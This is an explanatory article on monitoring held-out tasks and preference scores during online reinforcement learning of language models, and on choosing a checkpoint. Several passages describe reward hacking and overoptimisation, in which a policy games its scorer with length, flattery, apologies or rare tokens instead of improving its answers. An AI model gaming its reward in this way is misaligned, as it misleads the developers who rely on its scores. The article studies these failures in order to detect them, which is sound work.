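# Monitoring held-out tasks and preference scores during online training, and choosing a checkpoint

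## Online training, its two kinds of reward, and why the last checkpoint may not be the best

Online training is a form of reinforcement learning that developers apply to a language model after it has learned from large amounts of text and, usually, from examples of good answers. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and a copy saved at a particular training step a *checkpoint*.

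A long run produces many checkpoints, and the last one is sometimes a poor choice even though it has had the most training. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, allows for this when it compares training methods. If a policy deteriorates late in its run, the comparison can use an earlier checkpoint that did better on held-out tasks.

### One step of training

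At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, has the policy write several answers to each, gets a score for every answer, and updates the policy. The answers to one prompt differ because the policy picks each next word partly at random. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or 512 scored answers a step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The training program also saves a checkpoint every so often.

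In online training, the answers come from the current policy or a recent version of it. For example, R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time, which DeepSeek split into 16 training batches before generating more. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the two on a summarising task by tracking the win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred the policy's summary to the starting model's. Around step 3,500, the offline policy's win rate dropped sharply while the online policy's kept rising. The researchers attributed the drop to overfitting the old answers.

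Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also found that online training beat offline training in maths. Their starting model solved 47.4% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 53.7% after offline training and 58.7% after online training. Training worked just as well, at 58.9%, when the copy of the model that writes the answers was refreshed only once every 100 updates.

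### From scores to an update

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. It computes an *advantage* for the answer and makes every token (word piece) in it more likely if the advantage is positive, less likely if it is negative:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

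If 4 of 16 answers to a maths question are right and score 1, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores for that question.

Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) keeps one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers or, for maths, a random right answer and a random wrong one. The update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against their probabilities under a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the starting model.

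Both methods learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In GRPO, this can turn a small scoring flaw into a strong bias. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, but the scorer gives the longer ones an extra hundredth of a point. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into full-size advantages, which push the policy towards length as hard as they would otherwise push it towards correctness. Lanchantin and colleagues left the division out of their version, so small score differences produce small advantages.

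### Verifiers and reward models

A *verifier* checks an answer against something fixed, such as a reference answer or a set of tests. For the prompt "A bag holds four marbles, two of them red. What is the chance of drawing a red one?", the reference answer is 1/2, so an answer that ends in 1/2 scores 1 and one that ends in 1/3 scores 0. The verifier must also accept equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 2/4, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a dedicated tool rather than matching text exactly. For code, the verifier runs the policy's program on test cases.

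Some questions don't suit verifiable rewards. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training questions because their correctness was hard to determine. Lanchantin and colleagues also left out multiple-choice questions, because a policy can be rewarded for guessing correctly without any useful reasoning.

A *reward model* covers prompts that have no reference answer. Guo and colleagues illustrate preferences with a request for recommended places to visit in Paris. One answer suggests Notre-Dame, and another advises the traveller to avoid Paris and go to the countryside. No program can mark either answer correct, but most people who asked would prefer the first. Developers collect many such pairs, label the better answer in each, and train a model to give the better answer the higher number. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to preferences:

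chance that answer A is preferred to answer B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. The scores have no ceiling, and they have no natural zero because adding ten to all of them would not change these probabilities.

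The labels sometimes come from another model. For R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its DeepSeek-V3 model judge each pair of answers four times with their order randomised, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on this kind of training, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" (Lambert, in *Lecture 9*), because the reward model is an approximation and the preference data behind it capture only part of what people want.

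R1-Zero, which was trained only with verifiers and format rules, shows why many runs use both sources of reward. Its accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its answers were hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and were of limited use for tasks like writing. DeepSeek trained the successor, R1, in several stages, the last of which used both verifiers and reward models. During that stage, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, because verifier-only training had already achieved most of the possible gain in maths. Lanchantin and colleagues mixed both rewards in every batch, and their model did about as well on each kind of task as one trained on that kind alone, or better.

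More recent runs often add rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a judge model to check one by one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites several technical reports on large models that use rubrics alongside programmatic checks. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites work in which combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. A rubric makes the judge's task more explicit, but the score is still a model's judgment, so it belongs with the preference scores.

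DeepSeek used no reward models for reasoning tasks, and it used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, with more steps using that reward, the policy may start *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

### KL divergence and why runs penalise it

Another precaution is to keep the policy close to the model it started from. A reward model is trained on a certain range of answers, and its errors matter most when the policy drifts towards answers that exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for penalizing *KL divergence*, the usual measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved.

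To estimate it, sample an answer from the policy. Take the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives this answer, subtract the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives it, and average over many answers. For two identical models the result is zero. If the policy's answers are typically a hundred times likelier under the policy than under the starting model, it is ln 100, or about 4.6. Training then maximises

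average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of moving away.

Setting β too high reduces the policy's capability. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared two values in otherwise equal runs. The policy kept its capability with β at 0.001, but with β at 0.1 it ended more than five percentage points below ordinary GRPO.

A small β restrains the policy very little. In theory, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with β at 0.001. At that setting, if a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one, its probability relative to the wrong one grows by a factor of e^1000, a number with over 400 digits. A penalty that weak puts almost no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model. How far it actually moves depends more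 on the learning rate and the length of the run, which is one reason the stopping point matters so much.

DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty applied only to how far the policy had moved since the last replacement. Measuring the total drift in such a setup requires a separate copy of the starting model.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that even a well-set KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but doesn't control the direction of the change. A policy can reach the same KL divergence by producing better explanations or more flattery.

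### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes two failures that can make a later checkpoint worse than an earlier one even as the score on the training prompts keeps rising.

In *overfitting*, the policy has learned the particular training prompts, and the same measure falls on new prompts. The risk grows as training repeats the same prompts. R1-Zero's training went through its questions about 1.6 times. Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps in their instruction-following runs, or about 47 passes.

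In *overoptimisation*, the score keeps rising on new prompts too, but it no longer tracks quality, because the policy has learned to produce what the scorer rewards rather than better answers. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly.

| Measurement | Overfitting | Overoptimisation |
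| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained-on score, training prompts | rises | rises |
| Trained-on score, held-out prompts | stalls or falls | rises |
| Independent score, held-out prompts | stalls or falls | rises, then falls |

The run optimises the trained-on score, while an independent score measures the same quality from a source that the run does not optimise. Held-out prompts alone are not enough, as the middle row of the table shows, because the scorer stays the same. A reward model that overrates length will also overrate it on prompts that the policy has never seen, so the curve looks good on both the training and held-out prompts.

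*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint at every step and scores them all on the same fixed set of fresh examples, excluding any that also occur in the training data. It then selects the checkpoint with the best score. This guards against overfitting and against picking a favourite by hand, but because the same scorer supplied the training reward, it cannot expose a flaw in the scorer. The separate benchmarks that the project kept out of the selection are needed to check for that.

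Which checkpoint looks better can depend on the scorer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric preferred the trained checkpoint, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Much of the apparent gain was in criteria that reward the presence of something, such as completeness. Under a learned reward, quality rises and then falls in a pattern regular enough that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) fitted a formula to it.

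Programmatic rewards are safer, but they can still be misleading. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book about training with such rewards on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### From measurements to a checkpoint

Before training starts, whoever runs it has to decide which held-out tasks to use and how often to run them, and find at least one scorer that the run does not optimise. During the run, they have to read the curves, which includes distinguishing a real decline from noise and better answers from ones that only hide their flaws better.

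It is hard to know when to stop training because some runs improve late. R1-Zero's performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its answers. Stopping at step 8,000 would have missed that improvement.

*Credit Where It Matters* selects the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks, both for its new method and for every method it compares. Selection is simple with one score, but when there is both a verifiable score and a preference score, the best checkpoint by one may not be the best by the other, and developers have to decide how much each should count. According to Lambert, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 did not release the checkpoints with the highest judged chat scores, choosing instead one that was stronger in maths, code and reasoning.

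The chosen checkpoint still needs to be tested on tasks that weren't used to choose it, because the validation score that got it chosen is partly due to luck. *Credit Where It Matters* reserves two versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of terminal tasks, for this purpose. It makes five attempts at each task and repeats the whole evaluation three times. The spread between repetitions indicates how noisy the measurement of that one checkpoint is, but finding out how much results vary between training runs requires training more than once.

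## Choosing the held-out tasks, their size and how often to run them

Developers use held-out tasks to steer a training run and pick a checkpoint, to watch for the loss of skills that the run does not train, and, at the end, to measure how good the chosen checkpoint is. A task that has already influenced a decision gives a biased final measurement, so developers divide their data into layers and restrict who sees each layer and when.

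### Four layers of data

| Layer | What a fall suggests | Who looks, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training prompts | Unstable training, or a harder batch | The training team, at every step |
| Validation set: new prompts of the same kind | Overfitting, if the training score is still rising | The training team, at regular intervals |
| Benchmarks of skills that the run does not train | Skill loss | The training team, less often |
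| Unseen tests | Gains that do not carry over to new tasks | Nobody, until the choice of checkpoint is final |

The score on the training prompts needs no extra compute, because the run already calculates it, but it is weak evidence of broader improvement. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained a family of open models with verifiable rewards on two sets of maths problems and on instructions with checkable constraints. The training score rose on all three, but the average over a wider set of evaluations did not always rise.

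The third layer catches runs that do well on one task but worse on others. Some of the smaller Tülu 3 runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, against 87.6% for the released model, but they tended to do worse on other tasks. A team watching only maths would have missed this.

An unseen test becomes part of the validation set once someone acts on its score, for example by changing the training data because the score was poor.

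### A worked set-up

The Meta study by Lanchantin and colleagues has most of these layers. For maths, the researchers filtered NuminaMath, a public collection of problems with reference answers, down to 261,440 problems and set aside 1,980 of these for validation and another 1,980 for testing.

For instruction following, they trained on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and validated on about 470 prompts from two other collections. The validation prompts therefore come from a slightly different distribution, so a checkpoint that had only adapted to the habits of WildChat users would gain less on them than on a random sample of WildChat.

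AlpacaEval 2.0 was one of the final benchmarks, so the researchers removed every validation prompt that also appears in it. Otherwise they would have chosen the checkpoint partly by its results on prompts from that benchmark.

The final maths benchmarks were MATH500, AMC23 (a contest with 40 problems) and the 1,980 test problems. The final instruction-following benchmarks were AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, with two versions of GPT-4 as judges. These judges were the only independent scorers of instruction-following, because the validation score came from the reward model used in training.

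For runs that trained on both kinds of task, the researchers fixed this selection rule:

selection score = (verifiable reward on the maths validation set + length-normalised reward on the instruction validation set) ÷ 2

They computed it for the checkpoints of a run of up to 15,000 steps and chose the checkpoint with the highest value. "Length-normalised" means they adjusted the reward model's score for the length of the answer.

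The set-up has no separate benchmark for skills that neither reward trains, such as recalling facts or refusing dangerous requests. In the runs with only one reward, the benchmarks for the other task partly served this purpose.

### Development tasks and unseen tasks

Developers of general-purpose models make hundreds of decisions about data and settings while looking at benchmark scores, so they have to keep whole benchmarks unseen as well as individual prompts. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) used six of their ten benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU, to develop their open base models. They did not run the models on the other four, which included a harder version of MMLU and the quiz set TriviaQA, until the models were ready for release.

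They found that gains on the development tasks "largely translate" to the held-out ones. For example, from the previous 7-billion-parameter model to the new one, MMLU scores rose from 54.3% to 63.7%, and scores on its harder version rose from 22.1% to 31.0%. This evidence comes from pretraining, where a model learns from large amounts of text, but online training optimises a much narrower score.

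One of the four held-out benchmarks, GSM8K, did not stay entirely unseen. When the team noticed poor maths ability after the main stage of pretraining, it used 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems for development and reported final scores on the remaining 1,119. It then added GSM8K's training problems and much synthetic maths to the training data. The rise from 27.7% to 67.5% on the remaining test problems is therefore a real gain on new problems of a type the model had trained on, but it is little evidence of improvement in skills the team did not target.

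Lambert and colleagues paired development and unseen benchmarks by skill, which makes overfitting easier to locate. They developed on MATH and GSM8K for maths and HumanEval for coding, and kept DeepMind Mathematics and BigCodeBench unseen. Safety was the only skill without an unseen benchmark. They also designed the prompts for the unseen suite independently, so that a model could not do well just by learning the format of the development suite.

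The most informative pair is IFEval and IFEval-OOD. IFEval tests whether a model follows 25 types of constraint that a program can check. The reinforcement learning prompts drew on the same types. For IFEval-OOD, the team wrote 52 new types, such as using an emoji at the end of every sentence. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD.

Part of that gap may exist because the new constraints are harder. An earlier training stage gives a cleaner comparison. Adding synthetic data aimed at particular skills raised the IFEval score from 53.6% to 72.8%, while the IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 18.0% to 17.6%. The model had learned the 25 constraints rather than the general skill of following constraints.

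The reinforcement learning stage did better, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's average by half a point on both suites. Its DeepMind Mathematics score rose by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 1.7 points on MATH. A half-point gain is too small to prove anything, but these results show no sign that choosing a checkpoint on MATH and IFEval, as the team did, hurt the model's performance on unseen maths.

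### How overlap gets in

Overlap often arises when researchers choose validation items for convenience. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on one maths problem at a time and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They chose among the checkpoints using 192 items, 96 from MATH500 and 96 from We-Math, a benchmark of 1,740 problems. They then reported scores on all of MATH500 and We-Math, including those 192 items.

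Suppose luck raises the chosen checkpoint's score on the 96 MATH500 selection items by five points. Those items make up 19% of the benchmark, so the full score would be about one point too high. The largest model's reported gain on MATH500 was exactly one point. On We-Math, the selection items make up only 5.5% of the benchmark, so the same five-point error would raise the full score by less than 0.3 points, compared with a reported gain of 1.9.

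Cui and colleagues acknowledged the possible bias and also evaluated their models on the remaining 404 and 1,644 problems. This is the right fix after the fact and removes the bias, but a one-point gain on 404 problems is still only about four more correct answers, which is well within chance. Drawing the selection problems from outside the reported benchmarks prevents the bias.

Near-duplicates are harder to spot than shared items. Many datasets contain several variants of one problem, and a random split can put one variant in the training data and another in the validation set. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split prevents this.

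### The sampling error of a score

A validation score is an estimate, because the problems are a sample of all those that could have been in the set. If a policy solves a share p of such problems, the result on one problem is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent problems divides the variance by n, and the square root is the standard error:

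standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a checkpoint solves 57% of 500 problems, the standard error of its score is √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 53% to 61%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many problems.

The formula assumes that the problems are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. For one model, the standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent, but 1.62 when they were grouped by problem. On DROP, where many questions share a text passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. A validation set with ten versions of each problem therefore gives a much less precise score than its number of questions suggests.

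**Several answers per problem.** A policy may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, which adds to the error in the measured score. Averaging several answers to each problem reduces this part of the error, but not the part that comes from the choice of problems.

The results of Lanchantin and colleagues let us separate the effect of randomness in the answers from that of the choice of problems. They generated 50 answers to every MATH500 problem, and their model trained on both rewards averaged 57.3%. They report a "standard error" of 1.4 points over the 50 repetitions. This must be the spread from one pass through the problems to the next, since the standard error of a 50-pass average would be about seven times smaller. Variances add, so the total variance of 4.9 (2.2²) consists of 2.0 (1.4²) from the randomness of the answers and 2.9 from the choice of problems. Even an unlimited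 number of answers per problem would only reduce the standard error from 2.2 to 1.7 points.

Miller shows that repeated answers can remove up to two-thirds of the variance when problem difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. On MATH500 they could remove only about 40%, because the policy reliably solves or reliably fails more of its problems.

**Comparing checkpoints on the same problems.** To choose a checkpoint, developers need the difference between two scores more than either score alone. If the two checkpoints answer different problems, the errors of both scores add up. If they answer the same ones, a hard set of problems lowers both scores and most of that error cancels. The comparison then uses the difference on each problem:

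standard error of the difference = √(variance of the per-problem differences ÷ n)

Suppose one checkpoint solves 285 of 500 problems and a later one solves 300. The later checkpoint solves 60 that the earlier one failed, and fails 45 that the earlier one solved. The gain is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so it could easily be chance. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 3.1.

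Training need not explain most of the 105 changed results, because with the MATH500 figures above, two passes by the same checkpoint would disagree on about 98 problems. Repeated answers are most useful here, since pairing has already removed the error from the choice of problems. The next table uses the same figures to give standard errors, in points, for 500 problems.

| Answers per problem | One score | Difference, separate problems | Difference, same problems |
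| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The last column is a best case, in which the same problems are hard for both checkpoints. This is a reasonable approximation for neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints far apart in the run will differ more in which problems they can solve, so the error will be larger.

**How many problems are enough.** Miller also gives a formula for planning. To detect a true difference of size d four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of problems must be about

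n = 7.85 × variance of the per-problem differences ÷ d²

In his example, detecting a 3-point difference between two moderately similar models takes 969 problems if there is no randomness in the answers. Detecting the same difference between neighbouring checkpoints, using the MATH500 figures, takes about 1,700 problems with one answer each, or about 430 with four answers each.

Both options require about 1,700 answers. When enough good problems are available, one answer to each of 1,700 problems is better, because using more problems also averages out real differences in what the checkpoints can solve. Repeated answers to the same problems are useful when there aren't enough good ones.

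### Why a small contest is a poor monitor

Many reports on maths training show a curve for AMC23 or the AIME. A year's AIME set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Cui and colleagues trained their smallest model in three stages, after which it scored 16.7%, 6.7% and 13.3% respectively on AIME 2025, or five, two and four problems. Over the same stages, its MATH500 score rose from 72.4% to 74.0% to 75.4%.

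AIME also distorted the average. Between the first and second stages, the model improved on the three larger benchmarks, but the average of all four fell from 40.1% to 39.0% because the model solved three fewer AIME problems, which outweighed those gains. Anyone choosing between the two checkpoints by the average would have picked the first, which was worse on the three larger benchmarks.

On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the model that Lanchantin and colleagues trained on both rewards scored 31.7%, with a spread of 6 points between passes. Two single passes by the same checkpoint would often differ by 8 points or more. Sampling fifty answers per problem reduces that spread to below one point, but it requires as many answers as a single pass through 2,000 problems, and the chance selection of the 40 problems would still leave an error of about 4 points. A contest therefore makes more sense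 as a final benchmark with many answers per problem than as a curve to watch during the run.

The same arithmetic applies to small coding sets. The Tülu 3 team used 148 problems from BigCodeBench as an unseen test, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 9.5% to 7.4% during reinforcement learning, a difference of three problems.

### Noise from the training itself

Every update changes the policy slightly, so a score can also move up and down between neighbouring checkpoints without any lasting trend. Standard errors leave out this variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied it in pretraining in *Signal and Noise*. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge varied within a 1.7-point range.

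One study defined a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the score over a model's last few checkpoints, and its signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of comparable models. It divided both by the mean score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well whether a ranking of small models would also hold for larger ones (R² = 0.63). Neither signal nor noise predicted this on its own.

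A smaller benchmark was sometimes better. Decisions based on only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios were right 2.6 percentage points more often than decisions based on the full benchmark. Wrong reference answers may partly explain this. Of 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

All of this evidence comes from pretraining, and online training may produce a different kind of noise. But a team can easily apply the same method to saved checkpoints from an earlier run, comparing how much each benchmark's score changed over the whole run with how much it fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints. A benchmark whose score fluctuated as much as it changed overall is not worth running often. Using an earlier run is important because a team that drops benchmarks after seeing the current run can easily drop the ones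 with bad results.

Heineman and colleagues also averaged scores over neighbouring checkpoints, which raised the share of correct decisions from 68.9% to 71.3% for their 30-task average. A moving average also made it easier to predict from partly trained models which would be ahead at the end. In online training, though, an average reacts late to a sudden collapse, so the raw scores belong on the same chart.

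They also replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, which raised the signal-to-noise ratio on GSM8K from 1.2 to 7.0. This remedy transfers less well to online training, because the policy usually reasons before it answers and can get better at reaching the right result while its wording moves away from the reference solution. Miller likewise recommends using such probabilities only for tasks that the model answers without reasoning first.

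### Keeping the measurement fixed

Two checkpoints are comparable only if everything except the policy stays the same, including the problems, the prompt, the sampling settings, the maximum answer length and the program that extracts the final answer. Lambert and colleagues found that extracting answers more flexibly could raise MATH scores by up to 10 points, which is more than many training runs gain. Their models also tended to write answers in LaTeX even on DeepMind Mathematics, which does not ask for it, and this sometimes made the extraction program fail. Reading some of the answers marked wrong is useful because a change in format can look like a change in ability.

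Sampling temperature controls how randomly the policy chooses words. Lanchantin and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0 and ran their final benchmarks at 0.6, which is closer to how people use the model. The two settings don't have to match as long as each stays fixed.

Miller argues that lowering the temperature to zero just to get steadier scores is a mistake. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across the questions, so its average score is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the average rises to 75% although the model is the same. The variance between questions also grows about fivefold, and sampling more answers to each question can't reduce it.

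The maximum answer length needs particular care because answers often become longer during training. If the evaluation cuts them off earlier than training does, a policy that has learned to reason for longer will seem to get worse.

### A schedule and its cost

The interval between evaluations has to be shorter than the time in which a run can go wrong. In one stage of the *ReSI-Math* experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model started with 10 correct answers out of 16 on the problem it was training on. It had 6 after both 50 and 100 steps, 4 after 150 and none after 200. Evaluating every 200 steps would have revealed the collapse only when it was complete.

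The amount of training in a step varies between runs, however. The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 1,856 answers per step, gained more than 5 points on MATH in 25 steps. Lambert and colleagues evaluated the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and the 70-billion-parameter model every 40. The planned length of the 70-billion-parameter run works out at 625 steps, and the run took 60 hours, so the team had new scores about every four hours.

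The following schedule is an example for a run of 1,000 steps with 512 answers per step, the same number as in R1-Zero's training. The validation sets are the same size as those in the Meta study.

| When | What to run | Answers each time | Total answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | Training score, KL divergence and answer length | none extra | 0 |
| Every 50 steps, unless the full suite is due | 1,980 maths problems and 470 instructions, one answer each | 2,450 | 36,750 |
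| At the start and every 200 steps | The same sets with four answers per maths problem, plus 3,000 items on untrained skills | 11,390 | 68,340 |
| Once, after the choice | 2,000 unseen items with four answers each, for the starting model and the chosen checkpoint | 16,000 | 16,000 |

The run at step 0 is essential because it provides the baseline for measuring skill loss. The frequent evaluation can detect a difference of about 2 points in maths between neighbouring checkpoints, and the fuller one about 1 point, judging by the spread between passes that Lanchantin and colleagues found on their 1,980 test problems. Evaluating more often would give more candidates to choose from, but it would also make it more likely that one of them scores high by chance.

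The schedule takes about 121,000 answers, a little under a quarter of the 512,000 that the policy generates during training. It adds a much smaller share to the running time, because evaluation involves no updates. For the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, generating the answers for one step took about 550 seconds, while updating the model and copying the new parameters took about 1,525. With those proportions and answers of similar length, the schedule would add about 6% to the run. Preference scoring adds to this, since a reward model or judge has to score nearly 10,000 answers to instructions. An independent judge that charges per answer may be the most expensive part of the evaluation.

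Some of the generation may add no time to the run. In the asynchronous set-up that Lambert and colleagues describe, some processors generate answers while others update the policy. If the two fully overlap at the speeds above, the generating processors are idle for about 950 seconds per step, long enough to generate about 3,200 more answers, which exceeds the number needed for one of the frequent evaluations.

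## Keeping preference scores comparable through a run

A verifiable score of 60% means the same thing at step 100 and at step 1,000, as long as the problems and the verifier stay fixed. Preference scores are harder to compare across steps because they come from a model or a person with biases, and training can push the policy towards responses that score well because of those biases.

The easiest way to get a preference score is to use the training reward model to score answers to held-out prompts. A second reward model, which the run does not optimise, can score the same answers. The other options are to measure the trained model's win rate against a fixed set of answers, using a judge model, or to have people compare answers.

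| Instrument | Cost | What it misses | Can the run exploit it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training reward model | Very low, since the run already has it loaded | Its own flaws | Yes, directly |
| Second reward model | Low: one more pass over each answer | Flaws that both reward models share | Only through shared flaws |
| Judge's win rate | A call to a large model for every comparison | Errors the judge can't spot, and small gains when the win rate is near 100% | Through shared biases, such as length and formatting |
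| Human comparison | Hundreds or thousands of votes | Errors that look convincing | Through the same biases, which reward models partly learned from people |

### What a reward-model number means

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no predicted preference, and the constant can differ between prompts. For example, a reward model could add 5 to every answer about cooking and subtract 3 from every answer about tax law. The average score over a validation set is therefore only useful for comparing checkpoints on the same prompts, where these constants cancel. If a team swaps some prompts halfway through a run, the average can jump even though the policy hasn't changed.

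The formula does suggest a unit, since each extra point multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 2.7. But this only holds if the reward model's confidence is right. An overconfident one spreads the same answers over a wider range, so a rise from 14 to 19 on one reward model may be a smaller improvement than a rise from −1.2 to 0.8 on another. (For the same reason, a reward needs rescaling before a selection rule averages it with anything else.)

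One way to keep preference scores comparable is to measure the share of prompts on which the checkpoint's answer outscores the starting model's. This share has the same meaning for any reward model. But it ignores the size of the score differences, and it stops being informative once the checkpoint wins on almost every prompt.

Rescaling can't fix a reward model that ranks answers wrongly. The ranking also tends to get worse during the run, as the policy's answers drift from those in the reward model's training data.

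*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A flaw like this barely affects accuracy on held-out pairs if few answers in the preference dataset contain an apology, but it matters a great deal once the policy apologises in every answer. A team can check for this by having people or a strong judge label a few hundred pairs of answers from the current checkpoint, then measuring the reward model's accuracy on those pairs.

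### Adjusting for length

The best-documented bias is towards long answers. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces it to people, who tend to prefer longer answers and pass that preference on to reward models through their labels.

Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, measured how well length alone predicts which answer is better. Their benchmark tests reward models and judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. One baseline always picks the longer answer. On hard prompts it matched 59.8% of human votes, slightly more than a reward model with 340 billion parameters (59.3%). On the task of telling correct answers from wrong ones, it was right only 46% of the time.

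In the instruction-following runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, answers grew longer over time, and the researchers attributed this to the reward model's length bias. They considered using a less biased reward model or penalising length in the training objective, but for simplicity they left training unchanged and chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward. They report that this "generalizes well", though their evidence is the final benchmark scores, not a comparison with choosing by raw reward. The method can only choose among the checkpoints that the run produced, so if all of them are too wordy, the chosen one will be too.

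How to normalise takes some thought. Dividing the score by the length looks natural, but it depends on the arbitrary zero point. Suppose a 200-word answer and a 400-word answer both score −2. Per word, that is −0.010 and −0.005, so the longer answer wins. Add 10 to every score, which changes no predicted preference, and the shorter answer wins by 0.04 to 0.02. A safer method is to estimate, from several starting-model answers to each prompt, how much the score rises with each extra word, and subtract that:

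adjusted score = score − b × (answer's length − starting model's average length on that prompt)

If b is 0.004 points per word and a checkpoint's answers are 150 words longer than the starting model's, the correction subtracts 0.6 points from the checkpoint's score. This is crude because longer answers are sometimes better, and b combines that real benefit with the bias. The correction also extrapolates when the policy writes answers longer than any the starting model wrote.

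In some of the Meta maths runs, answers instead became drastically shorter, and the validation reward fell with them. This is a reason to plot answer length next to the scores in any run.

**Length-controlled win rates.** AlpacaEval 2.0 has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the adjusted version that most papers now report. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form:

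chance that the judge prefers the model's answer = σ(model effect + instruction effect + length effect)

The procedure then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted win probabilities over all instructions, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes. For example, a 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If extra length accounts for all of that in the fitted model, the length-controlled win rate is 50%. The adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

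Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, has a similar option called style control. Its regression includes counts of headings, lists and bold passages as well as length.

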